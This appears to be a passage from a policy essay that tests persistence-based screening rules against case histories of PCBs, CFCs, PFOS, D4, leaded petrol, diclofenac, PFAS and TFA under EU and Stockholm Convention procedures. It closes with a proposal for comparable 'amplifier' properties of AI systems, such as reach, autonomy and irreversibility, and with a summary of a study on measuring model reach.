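PCBs are a weak test of any rule, because experts looked at PCBs when they chose the cutoffs. They are more useful for showing how long it took to discover the harm. Companies began making PCBs in 1929, and scientists first reported them in the environment in the late 1960s. Scientists then found evidence that PCBs damaged reproduction in Baltic seals and white-tailed eagles, and in the 1980s they learned that PCBs could also affect unborn children. Some western countries had begun to restrict PCBs in the late 1970s, while companies elsewhere kept making them.

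PCB 180 has a half-life of 114 years, so about three-quarters of what was in soil at the time of those first restrictions would still be there today. Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate that PCB contamination cost the European Union as much as 75 billion euros between 1971 and 2018.

CFCs are a harder test because they differ from PCBs in almost everything except persistence. Companies had been producing them since the late 1930s. James Lovelock, whose detector made it possible to find them in the open air, concluded in 1973 that their presence was "no conceivable hazard". The following year, other scientists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone.

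Lovelock's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence of the time. CFCs were not toxic at the levels he found, and they did not build up in animals. For the same reasons, they do not meet the PBT, vPvB or Stockholm Convention criteria. If a government proposed listing them under the convention today, they might not even meet its adverse effects criterion, which, as McLachlan notes, leaves out effects on non-biological systems such as the atmosphere.

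A persistence rule would flag CFCs, but only if it counted persistence in air, which the EU's cutoffs do not cover.

The time a persistence rule would have saved depends on the evidence regulators demanded. Manufacturers knew from the start that CFCs were stable, which was part of their appeal. Regulators could have limited CFCs on that basis alone more than thirty years before anyone suspected damage to the ozone layer. If they had waited for measurements in the open air, they would have gained only a few years, because researchers first detected CFCs there between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

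Even a few years' earlier warning would have mattered. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only cuts in certain CFCs, and later amendments set a phase-out by 2000. The ozone layer will still take decades to recover. Governments were lucky that industry quickly found replacements, though many of these are strong greenhouse gases.

### PFOS and the bioaccumulation criterion

McLachlan uses PFOS and its relative PFOA as examples of false negatives, dangerous chemicals that a screen wrongly clears. Both are extremely persistent and harmful and travel far, but neither has a bioconcentration factor (BCF) above the Stockholm Convention's cutoff of 5,000.

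Governments listed PFOS anyway. The convention's review committee conceded that PFOS missed the cutoff and did not clearly biomagnify in fish, but argued that it builds up in air-breathing predators and that animals in remote regions carried high levels of it. The case for PFOA was weaker, because some studies found biomagnification and others did not. The committee relied on selected studies of air-breathing animals, and governments listed PFOA in 2019.

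The convention therefore reached the right result in both cases, but only after experts had argued against applying one of its criteria strictly. They could do this because the chemicals were already widely known to be harmful. Fewer people would have argued for restricting a chemical with the same properties but no record of harm, and PFOS was once such a chemical. Companies had made chemicals of this family since the late 1940s, and researchers found organic fluorine in human blood in 1968, but large-scale investigation began only in the 2000s.

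McLachlan adds that such arguments would fail for a harmful chemical that people take in through drinking water and quickly excrete, because it might never reach high levels in people or top predators. To list it, governments would have to waive the bioaccumulation criterion.

McLachlan traces the problem to the chemicals scientists knew about in the 1990s. The experts who drafted the criteria finished in 1999, when the main worry was chlorinated chemicals that accumulated in seals and in the people who ate them. By his count, governments had added 16 chemicals to the original twelve, and 15 of the 16 contained chlorine or bromine. This may be because the screen misses other kinds of chemicals, because governments propose chemicals resembling those they already know, or because chlorinated and brominated chemicals really are the most harmful.

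The EU now lets assessors weigh other evidence of bioaccumulation. It has classed PFHxS, a close relative of PFOS, as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, so PFOS would probably qualify too. Under a rule based on persistence alone, assessors would not need the argument about fish and seals.

According to Cousins and colleagues, counting effects on the immune system has lowered estimates of the safe levels of such chemicals by orders of magnitude. PFOS levels in people started to fall after the manufacturer 3M acted between 2000 and 2002, but levels in the environment and wildlife still showed no clear trend by 2019.

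### D4 and criteria met in different places

D4 is McLachlan's example of the opposite error, a false positive. It formally meets all four of the convention's screening criteria, but each in a different part of the environment.

| Criterion | Where D4 meets it | Why this may not add up to a global threat |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Sediment, with a half-life of 242–365 days | Half of it degrades within about 4 days in water, so little reaches remote sediment |
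| Bioaccumulation | Fish | In remote regions, most D4 is in the air, and it does not build up in mammals |
| Long-range transport | Air; winter levels in Svalbard resemble those in southern Sweden | Very little of it settles on soil or water |
| Adverse effects | Fish and water fleas, above 5 micrograms per litre | That is about a tenth of the most that water can dissolve |

PCBs meet all the criteria in the same place. They reach remote seas, last there, accumulate in the animals there and harm them. The four properties multiply one another only when they occur in the same place.

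D4 is extremely volatile. An estimate for Europe, using information available in 2009, put releases at about 1,430 tonnes a year to air and 54 to water. At equilibrium, a litre of air holds 490 times as much D4 as a litre of water, compared with 0.0033 times for PCB 180. For air alone to keep water at the harmful level of 5 micrograms per litre, it would therefore have to contain

490 × 5 = 2,450 micrograms per litre

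or about 2.5 grams of D4 in every cubic metre. The ratio is lower in cold water, but no remote place has air remotely like that.

McLachlan uses a global model by the environmental chemists Xu and Wania to compare how much of each chemical collects in the Arctic. They simulated emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year for 30 years. By the end, the Arctic held about 200 tonnes of PCB 180 and about half a kilogram of D4, a ratio of about 400,000 to one.

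They also simulated stopping D4 emissions after 40 years. Within six months, the amount in the global environment fell by a factor of about 300. D4 in sediment declined more slowly, with a half-life of one year, but most of it had come from local releases into water.

These results also count against a simple persistence rule. D4 would exceed a six-month cutoff because of its half-life in sediment, although nearly all of it disappears from the environment within months of a ban. A measure of overall persistence would avoid this mistake because it accounts for how little D4 reaches sediment. Industry scientists have asked regulators to give that measure more weight, and the D4 results support doing so.

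McLachlan instead wants the Stockholm screening to rely less on separate criteria and more on comparing modelled exposure in remote places with the levels that cause harm. The convention already asks for this comparison where possible. It works well for D4, whose effects on aquatic life are known. For a chemical with undiscovered effects, it has the same weakness as ordinary risk assessment, which depends on toxicity data. The model of what happens after a ban is more useful then, because it doesn't need those data.

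Whether D4 counts as a false positive also depends on the purpose of the rule. Unlike the Stockholm Convention's criteria, the EU's criteria for PBT and vPvB chemicals do not include how far a chemical spreads. D4 could harm life in a river below a sewage outlet without threatening the Arctic. The EU has classed D4 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and the model results give little reason to think that classification is wrong.

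McLachlan declares that Unilever, the European silicones industry and the chemical industry's research programme, among others, have funded his past research on D4 and similar compounds, but he declares no funding for this paper. He also co-wrote the papers on unknown planetary threats that argue for ranking chemicals by exposure, so he is not an opponent of precaution. In his view, wrongly clearing a chemical is worse than wrongly flagging one. The convention's review committee can correct a false alarm at the next stage, although by then it will have spent time on the chemical and companies will have faced uncertainty about the chemical's future.

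A related mistake is to assess the wrong molecule. Blepp, Groß and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention*, applied the convention's criteria to chemicals that governments had already listed or were reviewing. Pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, did not meet all the thresholds, but its breakdown product pentachloroanisole did.

### Lead in petrol

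Tetraethyl lead shows the limits of rules written for organic chemicals. It is organic, so assessors could measure its half-life, and it breaks down quickly in sunlight. But engines burned most of it and released inorganic lead in their exhaust. That lead has no half-life to compare with a cutoff, and the P-sufficient approach excludes metals.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and workers who made tetraethyl lead were dying of it in the 1920s, so governments did not need a screen for undiscovered harm in this case. The dispute was whether the small amounts in exhaust were harmful, which is a question for ordinary risk assessment. Governments took half a century to begin acting on the answer.

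An amplifier rule for metals would need a different measure, such as how far human releases raise a metal above its natural level. By that measure, leaded petrol was alarming from early on.

The end of leaded petrol also shows that exposure can fall much faster than the substance disappears. Average lead levels in Americans' blood dropped by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as refiners removed lead from petrol and manufacturers stopped using it to solder food cans. Most people had been taking in fresh lead from exhaust and food. Old lead remains in roadside soil and in the bones of people who grew up then, but most of it no longer reaches anyone in large amounts.

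### Diclofenac and the vultures

From the early 1990s, three species of vulture in South Asia declined by more than 95%. In 2004, researchers led by the veterinarian Lindsay Oaks traced the deaths in Pakistan to diclofenac. When a treated cow died soon after its last dose, the vultures that fed on the carcass absorbed the drug, and their kidneys failed within days.

No persistence rule would have flagged diclofenac. A living cow clears the drug within days, and sunlight quickly breaks it down in surface water. It can last longer in dark water, but that did not cause the vulture deaths. Ordinary toxicity testing also missed the danger, because nobody tests cattle medicines on vultures before selling them.

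The harm was multiplied by how farmers used diclofenac and how vultures feed, neither of which any property of the molecule would reveal. Diclofenac was cheap, and farmers used it across most of a subcontinent. Dozens of vultures can feed on a single carcass, so a lethal dose in fewer than one carcass in a hundred was enough to explain the collapse. Farmers also kept treating new animals, so the drug was always present somewhere in the vultures' food despite its short life.

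India, Pakistan and Nepal banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006. The drug disappears so fast that a ban can make carcasses safe almost as soon as farmers obey it, whereas a ban on PCBs could not have worked that quickly because they persist. Some farmers switched to diclofenac sold for human use, which delayed the benefit, but the decline in vultures slowed within a few years.

The vultures recover slowly because a pair raises at most one chick a year. A population reduced to 1% of its original size and then growing by 5% a year would need about 94 years to recover fully, even though the last of the drug disappeared within weeks. If the vultures had died out, the damage would have been permanent. Persistence measures how hard it is to end the exposure, not how hard it is to repair the harm.

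### Chosen with hindsight

Five of the six chemicals are in the table because people discovered serious harm, and D4 is there because a scientist wanted an example of a false alarm. The table therefore cannot show how often each rule would restrict a harmless chemical. A rule that restricted every chemical on the market would have caught PCBs, CFCs, PFOS and diclofenac, but nobody would want it because it would also restrict every harmless chemical.

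The cases also include only harms that people noticed. A persistent chemical remains for decades, so scientists have many chances to find it and link it to an injury. A short-lived one may cause harm and disappear before anyone looks. People noticed the vultures dying because they are large birds and rotting carcasses piled up without them. If diclofenac had killed an obscure soil insect instead, it might still be sold as a harmless drug. A list of known disasters would then make persistence look more important than it is.

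The verdicts also rest on modern measurements. A regulator in 1929 had no half-life for PCBs and no standard test for build-up in fish. PFOS fails the BCF test in the table, but nobody would have run that test in 1950.

A fair test of the rules would start with every chemical on sale in a year such as 1960. Researchers would apply each rule using the data available at the time, then trace the harm from all the chemicals, including those no rule flagged. Mass screenings do the first half of this, because they apply the criteria to whole inventories of chemicals.

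### How many chemicals mass screenings flag

In *Screening for PBT chemicals among the “existing” and “new” chemicals* (2012), one of the largest such screens, Strempel and colleagues compared the estimated properties of roughly 95,000 chemicals with the EU's cutoffs for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances. They flagged about 3%. Among 2,781 chemicals from the EU's former register of new substances, the share was 5%, so newer chemicals did not look safer.

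Other screenings produced very different numbers. Blepp and colleagues reviewed 18 of them for the German environment agency, including the five below.

| What the researchers looked for | Starting list | Chemicals selected |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity at EU levels | About 95,000 industrial chemicals | About 3,000 |
| Persistence and bioaccumulation at Stockholm levels | 65,000 industrial chemicals | Almost 2,000 |
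| Overall persistence above 195 days and travel of more than 5,000 km | Substances pre-registered under REACH | 68 |
| Persistence, bioaccumulation and long-range transport | Commercial inventories, including Canada's | 30, the top of a ranking |
| A combined score for all four Stockholm properties | 83 chemicals found in Arctic or Antarctic samples | 17 |

The results vary mostly because researchers asked different questions. The group that found 68 chemicals required them to travel about seven times as far as air moves at a typical wind speed in two days, the convention's cutoff. The researchers who ended with 17 started from chemicals that had already reached the poles and let a high score on one property offset a low score on another, which the convention generally does not allow. Only two of the 18 approaches considered all four Stockholm criteria. The starting list also matters. The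 list of substances pre-registered under REACH omits the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, so screening it could not have found diclofenac under any criteria.

Strempel and colleagues found that persistence data contributed most to the uncertainty in their count. Because most chemicals are not PBT substances, even a small error rate creates many false alarms. Suppose the estimates correctly flag 90% of true PBT substances and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. If they flag 2,850 of 95,000 chemicals, then about 1,080 of the 95,000 are true PBT substances. The screen would catch about 970 of those, and the other 1,880 or so on the list would be mistakes. Nobody knows the real error rates, but the example shows why being on such a list is enough reason to test a chemical but not to ban it.

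Reppas-Chrysovitsinos, Sobek and MacLeod (2017), in *In Silico Screening-Level Prioritization of 8468 Chemicals Produced in OECD Countries*, used four profiles to look for possible planetary threats. (The paper's text gives the number as 8,648.) Two profiles correspond to the Stockholm criteria and the vPvB class, without toxicity. The other two combine persistence with the distance a chemical travels in air or in water, and leave out bioaccumulation.

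For each profile, the team multiplied the relevant properties together and ranked each chemical's result against those of 148 well-studied chemicals. A score of 90 means the chemical's result was higher than 90% of that reference group.

| Profile | Properties multiplied | Scored over 90 | Over 90 in this profile only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent organic pollutant | Persistence, bioaccumulation, transfer to remote regions | 97 | 20 |
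| vPvB | Persistence, bioaccumulation | 114 | 63 |
| Airborne | Persistence, travel distance in air | 155 | 54 |
| Waterborne | Persistence, travel distance in water | 405 | 299 |

In total, 577 chemicals, or 6.7%, scored over 90 in at least one profile. Of these, 417 did so only in the airborne or waterborne profiles, so a screen that requires bioaccumulation would have missed nearly three-quarters of them. One was a refrigerant related to the CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol is phasing out. Dichloromethane, a solvent that other scientists had recently identified as a threat to the ozone layer, also scored high in the airborne profile.

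These results are encouraging for a method that uses no information about ozone, but they cover only two chemicals. The same profile also gave a high score to decabromobiphenyl, which hardly evaporates and can travel by air only on particles. Reppas-Chrysovitsinos and colleagues doubt that the particles stay aloft long enough for it to be a concern.

They warn that the scores do not measure risk, because they include neither effects nor actual emissions. The cutoff of 90 has no regulatory meaning. The software used tends to underestimate the half-lives of persistent chemicals. Its estimates are extremely uncertain for silicon compounds, which score high on both profiles that include bioaccumulation, so errors like the one for D4 may be common among them. The team also removed chemicals likely to carry an electric charge in the environment, which would exclude strong acids such as PFOS.

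For mobile chemicals, the best count comes from *Prioritised PMT/vPvM substances in the REACH registration database* (Arp, Hale and colleagues, 2023). Of the 13,405 registered structures it assessed, 343 were PMT or vPvM substances under the German environment agency's criteria, but only 259 were under the European Commission's looser wording.

The difference of 84 is small compared with the number of structures that remain undecided.

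| Conclusion under the German criteria | Structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PMT or vPvM | 343 | 2.6% |
| Persistent and mobile, toxicity unsettled | 421 | 3.1% |
| Possibly PMT or vPvM | 3,504 | 26.1% |
| Neither | 3,595 | 26.8% |
| No conclusion or no data | 5,542 | 41.3% |

Missing data are much more common for chemicals with low tonnages. The assessors reached no conclusion on 20% of structures registered above 10 tonnes a year, compared with 50% of those registered at 1 to 10 tonnes. They flagged 4.9% of the higher-tonnage group and 1.6% of the lower-tonnage group. Low-volume chemicals may really be less persistent or mobile, but at least some of the gap probably exists because companies have to supply less information about them.

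The count also depends heavily on the toxicity test. Of the 343 structures, 131 qualified only as vPvM, the class that requires no evidence of toxicity. Without that class, regulators would have had to wait for such evidence before flagging them. Another 421 were persistent and mobile but did not meet the vPvM criteria, and they stay off the list unless they are found to be toxic.

Arp and colleagues describe two chemicals, the solvent 1,4-dioxane and the fluorinated chemical PFBS, that were widespread in sources of drinking water before European authorities recognised them as toxic. The authorities took several more years to identify 1,4-dioxane as a carcinogen and PFBS as harmful to wildlife. Both chemicals are very persistent and very mobile (vPvM), so a vPvM rule could have flagged them during that time.

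## What follows when a chemical is flagged

A chemical that meets a set of criteria is not automatically banned. Under the Stockholm Convention, a ban requires governments to agree, after a committee has reviewed the chemical three times. In the EU, the first duties fall on the company that makes or imports the chemical, and authorities can then add stricter ones.

### Chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention

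Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos since the 1960s. The EU withdrew its approval in January 2020, largely because of evidence that it can harm children's developing brains, and proposed a worldwide ban the following year.

| Step | What the committee or governments decide | Chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Whether the chemical meets the convention's four screening criteria | Passed in January 2022 |
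| Risk profile | Whether its long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm | Postponed in 2022, adopted in October 2023 |
| Management evaluation | Which controls would work, what they would cost and what could replace the chemical | Adopted in September 2024 |
| Listing | Whether to ban or restrict it, and with which exemptions | Listed for elimination in May 2025 |

The screening result for chlorpyrifos is in the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Decision POPRC-17/4*. The committee also took decisions on methoxychlor, UV-328 and several other candidates at the same meeting.

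A chemical with no known harm would probably fail at the risk profile, if it got that far. By the third step, the committee has settled the question of harm and compares ways of controlling the chemical and their effects on farming and public health.

Governments exempted several uses of chlorpyrifos, including controlling certain pests on certain crops, ticks on cattle, and insects that attack wood in buildings. A government has to register for an exemption, which normally lapses after five years unless governments extend it. The whole process took about four years for an insecticide whose toxicity was already well known.

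### Emission estimates, priority lists and restrictions under REACH

Under REACH, a company must estimate and minimise emissions of a PBT or vPvB substance throughout its life cycle. The company must also recommend suitable measures to its customers, according to the text of Annex I in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.196* (2023), a note on a court case about the silicone compounds D4 and D5.

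Authorities can go further by identifying the chemical as a substance of very high concern. PBT and vPvB substances qualify, as do known or presumed carcinogens and some others. ECHA puts these substances on a candidate list. Companies can still sell a listed substance, but suppliers must tell business customers about any product that contains more than 0.1% of it.

The next stage is authorisation. Once the Commission moves a substance from the candidate list to the authorisation list, companies have to stop using it by a set date unless they get permission. For a PBT or vPvB substance, a company has to show that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. It cannot get permission by arguing that exposure is below a safe level.

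ECHA can handle only a limited number of applications, so it must choose which candidates to recommend first. Under Article 58(3) of REACH, it normally gives priority to substances with PBT or vPvB properties, wide dispersive use, or high volumes. Wide dispersive use means that many people or sites release the substance, as with a shampoo ingredient.

This is close to ranking substances by amplifiers. A cancer risk can put a substance on the candidate list but does little to raise its priority.

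ECHA scores each of the three factors out of 15 and adds the scores. D4 is both PBT and vPvB, and consumers wash it down the drain. Producers turn most D4 into other silicones, but that use is exempt from authorisation, so it does not count towards the volume. The table compares D4 with a carcinogen used only in factories, assuming 2,000 tonnes a year of each remain in scope. The scores in the table are illustrative, not ECHA's own.

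| Factor | D4 | Carcinogen used only in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 15 | 1 |
| Volume | 12 | 12 |
| Wide dispersive use | 15 | 5 |
| Total (out of 45) | 42 | 18 |

Adding the marks makes sense even though the factors multiply each other, because the volume mark rises by a fixed step for each tenfold increase in tonnage. It therefore works like a logarithm, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. The marks for properties and use are cruder, since nobody has measured how many tonnes a PBT classification is equivalent to.

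ECHA recommended D4 for authorisation in 2021. In practice the Commission has controlled it mainly through restriction, the other strong tool in REACH, in which authorities ban or limit particular uses across the EU and have to make the case themselves. Britain, then an EU member, proposed to restrict D4 and D5 in cosmetics that people wash off. The dates come from the judgment in the Copenhagen note:

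- April 2015: Britain submits the proposal.
- March 2016: ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) supports it.
- June 2016: the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) supports it too, but asks for a 24-month delay so that companies can adapt.
- January 2018: the Commission adopts the restriction.
- 31 January 2020: the last day on which companies can sell wash-off cosmetics with 0.1% or more of either substance.

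That was nearly five years for one group of products. In 2024 the Commission extended the restriction to most other cosmetics and many consumer products. For cosmetics that stay on the skin, the extension takes effect in June 2027.

Silicone producers challenged the first restriction in court. They argued that the Commission should first have set a threshold of acceptable risk, and that it had treated any emission as a risk without measuring how large the risk was. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in November 2023. It accepted that the precautionary principle normally calls for such a threshold, but held that REACH has its own procedure for these substances. It also found enough evidence that D4 and D5 could pose a risk once they reached water.

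The judgment lets authorities restrict any PBT or vPvB substance without calculating a safe level. But D4 and D5 both persist and accumulate, so the case did not decide whether persistence alone would be enough.

### Essential uses

The essential-use test is the usual answer to the objection that a persistence rule would ban useful products. Governments adopted it in 1992 under the Montreal Protocol, to decide who could go on using ozone-depleting chemicals, and the European Commission published its own version for the most harmful chemicals in April 2024. A use is essential only if it meets both conditions:

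1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
2. No acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible.

PFAS in ski wax fail the first condition. PFAS in firefighting foam meet it, but fail the second wherever fluorine-free foams work well enough. PFAS in some medical devices and protective clothing may meet both for now. Because the test applies to each use of a chemical, a government can allow the chemical in an implant and still ban it in a jacket. The government can also end the exemption when somebody develops a substitute.

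The second condition is hard to enforce because the company that sells a product usually knows the most about possible alternatives and has the least reason to find one. "Critical for the functioning of society" is also vague enough to cover many uses, from semiconductors to bridge paint.

Restrictions under REACH do not formally depend on the essential-use test. SEAC compares costs and benefits, which can give a different result. If banning a fluorinated coating on luxury watches would cost society 50 million euros a year and prevent 20 million euros of damage, SEAC could support an exemption, even though the coating would fail the test's first condition.

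### The restriction of PFAS as a class

Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues (2020) applied the argument about persistence to the whole PFAS family in *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management as a chemical class*. PFAS differ greatly in toxicity and bioaccumulation, but all of them contain fluorinated groups that are extremely hard to break down, so nearly every PFAS either stays as it is or turns into a smaller, stable PFAS. Cousins and colleagues concluded that regulators should manage PFAS as a class and phase out every non-essential use.

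Speed is another reason to treat PFAS as a class. If authorities assessed one a week, they would need about 190 years to assess 10,000.

Like any rule based only on persistence, the ban would include some harmless chemicals. Such mistakes matter more with PFAS because companies use them in so many products.

In July 2021, five countries (Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden) registered their intention to propose a restriction on PFAS. They submitted the proposal, which called for an almost complete ban, in January 2023. RAC adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026 and, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* (2026), found that the risks justify restricting the whole group.

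In a June presentation, ECHA (2026) summarised RAC's grounds as persistence, bioaccumulation, mobility and certain health effects. So the restriction does not rest on persistence alone, even though the whole group shares that property. RAC also wanted further measures for any exempted use, such as labels and instructions for safe disposal.

Both committees at first took a hard line on exemptions. Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) describes how RAC's opinion and SEAC's draft of March 2026 recommended dropping or greatly reducing many of the exemptions in the proposal. SEAC's final opinion, adopted on 19 November, leaves more room. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) gives the main terms:

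- SEAC supports a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions where the cost of banning a use outweighs the benefit.
- Companies would normally have 18 months to comply, and some uses would have 6.5 or 13.5 years.
- Eight sectors that SEAC did not assess in detail, including printing, machinery, military uses and some medical ones, would get a temporary exemption until somebody evaluates them.
- More exemptions may be necessary, but SEAC did not have the data to specify them.

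At the end of 2026, nothing in this restriction is binding. The Commission has to draft the legal text before member states vote on it. A spokeswoman said the Commission hoped to adopt rules as soon as possible (onvista, *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor*, 2026).

Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) sets out the positions before that vote. Norway and seven EU member states, including France and the Netherlands, want an EU-wide restriction. They point to a Commission estimate that stopping PFAS releases at source would save 110 billion euros by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than 1,000 billion. The Commission has promised to ban PFAS in everyday consumer products such as clothes and pizza boxes, with exceptions for sectors such as defence and health.

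Industry groups want as many exemptions as possible, for uses from aircraft to solar panels. The European drug makers' federation has warned that companies will move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting exemptions. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wants only temporary exemptions for essential uses that have no alternatives.

Those on that list disagree mostly about which uses should be exempt and for how long. Almost none of them defend unrestricted use, but the exemptions could remove most of the restriction's effect.

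### Trifluoroacetic acid

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is the smallest PFAS, and many others eventually break down into it. Its sources include refrigerants, pesticides and medicines. It dissolves easily in water and hardly degrades. The Brussels Times' *EU classifies TFA as 'toxic to reproduction'* cites a survey in which the Flemish environment agency found TFA at 88% of the surface-water sites it tested.

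People excrete half the TFA they take in within two or three days, so it does not build up in the body as PFOS does. For years, most scientists also thought its toxicity was low. TFA is therefore a good test of whether regulators will act on persistence and mobility without much evidence of harm.

At its meeting of 1 to 5 June 2026, the EU's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) unanimously recommended classifying trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) as both persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) and very persistent and very mobile (vPvM), according to *RAC-77* (2026), from the Italian environment institute ISPRA. RAC also recommended classifying TFA as a presumed human reproductive toxicant because of its effects on the unborn young of laboratory animals. *Confirmed*, from PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides, lists the evidence as eye and skeletal malformations in rabbits, immune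 and thyroid effects in rats, and signs of damage to sperm.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has also lowered the amount of TFA it considers safe to consume every day for life, from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The main reason was a change in levels of a thyroid hormone. EFSA added an extra safety margin because good data on cancer, long-term toxicity and effects on the developing immune system are still missing.

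Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) helped prepare the proposal for the new classification, but according to its *Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in food* (2026), health effects are unlikely at the levels known in food and drinking water. The reproductive damage appeared only at doses far above those in the environment. Refrigerant producers have long made a similar point about low exposure.

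The numbers support the BfR's position for now. Under the new limit, a 70-kilogram adult can take in about 0.98 milligrams of TFA a day. Drinking two litres of water a day would reach that limit only if the water contained 490 micrograms per litre. If tap water contains 1 microgram per litre, the margin is 490-fold, though TFA in food reduces it.

But the margin can shrink either because the level of TFA in water rises or because the limit is lowered. If the level doubled every ten years, it would reach the current limit in about 90 years. Before EFSA lowered the limit, it would have taken about 108. A ban imposed once the level reached the limit would do little for the people drinking the water, because TFA would stay in it.

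Hans Peter Arp, who led the count of mobile chemicals in the REACH database, regards TFA as a global threat because its accumulation is irreversible. This does not really contradict the BfR, which is describing today's exposure, while Arp is concerned about future exposure. Because TFA is so persistent, his concern seems the better guide to whether emissions should continue, though the BfR's assessment is more useful for judging whether the water is safe to drink.

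The new classification is not yet law. Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026) explains that RAC's opinion is only advice. The Commission still has to write it into the EU's classification rules. Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* cites Arp's estimate that this will take nine to fifteen months, until some time in 2027.

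In the meantime, companies must check their substances and mixtures against the EU's four classes. The deadline for substances already on the market passed on 1 November 2026. The deadlines for mixtures are 1 May 2026 for new ones and 1 May 2028 for those already on sale.

A vPvM classification mainly requires a warning label and information for users. The finding on reproduction may lead to stricter controls. EU rules limit pesticides and their "relevant" breakdown products in groundwater to 0.1 micrograms per litre each, and a breakdown product can count as relevant because it is toxic. PAN Europe already argues that the EU should stop approving pesticides that release TFA. Assessors can now flag a chemical without evidence of harm, but the strongest consequences may still depend on such evidence.

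### Delay, exemptions and substitutes

Each of these cases took, or will take, several years.

| Case | First formal step | Decision | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos, Stockholm Convention | 2021 | May 2025 | One year after official notice to governments |
| D4 and D5 in wash-off cosmetics | October 2014 | January 2018 | After 31 January 2020 |
| PFAS as a class | July 2021 | 2027 at the earliest | Normally 18 months after entry into force |
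| Classification of TFA | May 2025 | Probably 2027 | After a transition period |

Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) puts the formal evaluation of PFAS at almost five and a half years, and the five countries had been collecting evidence for more than a year before it began. If the restriction takes effect in mid-2027, most bans will start around the end of 2028. Uses with the longest exemption could continue until about the end of 2040.

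Long exemptions do more damage when a chemical persists. Suppose an exempted use releases 100 tonnes a year for 13.5 years. If the chemical never breaks down, 1,350 tonnes are in the environment when the exemption ends. If its half-life is 10 days, about 4 tonnes remain, and these soon break down. Regulators often base an exemption's length on how long companies need to find a substitute, but it should also depend on how long the chemical lasts.

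The EU's Court of Auditors criticised the handling of PFAS the day before SEAC's final opinion. Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026) notes that six years had passed since the EU pledged to phase out non-essential uses. The auditors also found that companies have not registered most PFAS, so authorities know little about their hazards. A duty to minimise emissions has little effect if nobody checks compliance, but onvista reported that companies largely check their own and that a third of EU countries carry out no inspections.

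Substitutes can have the same fault as the chemicals they replace. Authorities have banned some subgroups of PFAS, but companies quickly replaced them with similar ones, according to *EU*, a report on TFA in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. A restriction on the whole class is meant to prevent such substitutions.

Car air conditioning shows how a substitute can also solve one problem and add to another. Manufacturers first used a CFC, then replaced it with HFC-134a, which does not deplete the ozone layer but is a strong greenhouse gas. Many later switched to HFO-1234yf, which has little effect on the climate because it breaks down in the air within weeks. Nearly all of it turns into TFA, which persists. An assessor who looked only at the refrigerant's half-life would see an improvement on both predecessors and miss the TFA.

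## Finding and measuring the matching properties of AI systems

A property of an AI system counts as an amplifier only if it meets two conditions, both of which persistence meets for chemicals. It must increase the total harm, whatever the harm is, other things being equal, and it must be measurable before anyone has identified the harm.

Much of what developers test for fails the first part because it relates to only one kind of harm. For example, a model's ability to help people make biological weapons raises the risk of a biological attack but doesn't affect the risk of fraud or bad medical advice. A record of past accidents fails the second part because it exists only after the harm has happened.

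Reach, autonomy and irreversibility are better candidates. Irreversibility covers three separate questions: whether anyone can withdraw a model, whether anyone can undo what it did, and whether people have come to depend on it.

| Property | Closest chemical counterpart | When people can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Tonnage and wide dispersive use | After release, though a developer can forecast it |
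| Autonomy | Persistence | Before release from the design; in practice only afterwards |
| Withdrawing a model | Persistence | Before release |
| Undoing its actions | How slowly damaged wildlife recovers | Partly before release, from the tools it can use |
| Depending on it | How many products need the chemical | Only as use spreads |

### Reach

The most detailed proposal for measuring reach is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to inform the EU's AI Act, which treats reach as one factor in systemic risk. It does not represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers whose software sends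 the model requests, but not people who only read an article the model wrote. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models, and the figure would be useless to a regulator.

People use a model through an app or website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes a separate monthly count for each route.

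| Route | Who counts as a user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| App with accounts | Each registered user who sends more than N requests | Little; one account is usually one person |
| App without accounts | Each internet address that sends more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Each account holder who sends more than N requests | One account may power an app with many users |

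Röttger and colleagues don't set a value for N. It should be higher than 1, so that people who try a model once don't count, but low enough to include casual users. Companies that run apps on top of the API would also report their own users, to correct the API figure. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect that to make little difference.

Every company that offers a model to users would report its figures for that model, even if it did not develop it, and the authority would add up the figures for each model. This would work for open models that many companies host. It would also avoid a weakness of REACH, under which twelve companies that each import 90 tonnes of the same chemical all stay in a low testing band.

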